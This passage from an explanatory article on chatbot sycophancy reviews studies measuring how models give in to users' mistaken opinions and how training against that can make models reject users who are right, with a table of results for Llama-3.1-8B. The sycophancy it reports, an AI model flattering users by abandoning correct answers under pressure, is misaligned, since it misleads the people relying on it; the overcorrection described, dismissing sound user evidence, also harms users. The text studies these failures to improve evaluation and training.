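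Comparing a model's responses to users with opposite opinions requires no answer key, but rewarding the model for giving both groups the same verdict may be a mistake. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, the model agreed with one opinion about remote work every time and with the opposite opinion 10% of the time. It usually resisted the second group, but it may simply have favored the first group's opinion. A better test would be whether the model gives both groups the same arguments.

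Another objection is that people want kindness as well as accuracy, and stricter ratings might make chatbots less kind. Li and colleagues suggest giving user satisfaction less weight only where it conflicts with a needed correction. In the antibiotics example, kindness and accuracy conflict little. The best answer would sympathise about the cold and then explain why the tablets won't help. A company would reward that answer if it compared tone only among accurate answers.

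### When chatbots learn to resist too much

The best-supported objection is that a chatbot trained to resist users may also resist those who are right. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a user's hesitant suggestion of the right answer. After training on examples of disagreement with mistaken users, three models accepted the suggestion only 27% to 47% of the time. Models that were only prompted to think step by step accepted it 61% to 75% of the time.

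A high rate of accepting right suggestions isn't always good on this test, because the user offers no evidence and admits to being unsure. The models that reasoned step by step also gave in often when the user was wrong. But Beigi and colleagues trained other models with rewards for reasoning steps that made the correct answer more certain. These models resisted wrong suggestions much better and still accepted 65% to 80% of the right ones.

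*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pressure from evidence. The chatbot should keep its answer if the user with the cold only repeats that antibiotics will help, but change its advice if the user adds that a doctor has diagnosed a bacterial infection. The researchers measured how often models gave up a right answer under pressure and how often they corrected a wrong one after reading a reference note.

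They trained each model either only to resist pressure or to resist pressure and also accept evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. In a good result, the model gives in to pressure less often and accepts evidence more often.

| Test | Giving in, trained to resist | Accepting evidence, trained to resist | Giving in, trained on both | Accepting evidence, trained on both |
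|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training to resist pressure did serious damage on two of the four tests. Adding examples of evidence mostly repaired the damage for this model, but in mathematics the model then gave in more often than before any training. The combined training also failed to improve both habits on at least one test for each of the other three models. Ma and colleagues found that the two habits rely on many of the same model components, which may be why training one so often changes the other.

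Before this training began, all four models accepted the same reference note less often when the user presented it as their own opinion. Feedback that teaches a chatbot to distrust users' opinions could make this fault worse, so the examples should include users who are right and explain why in their own words.
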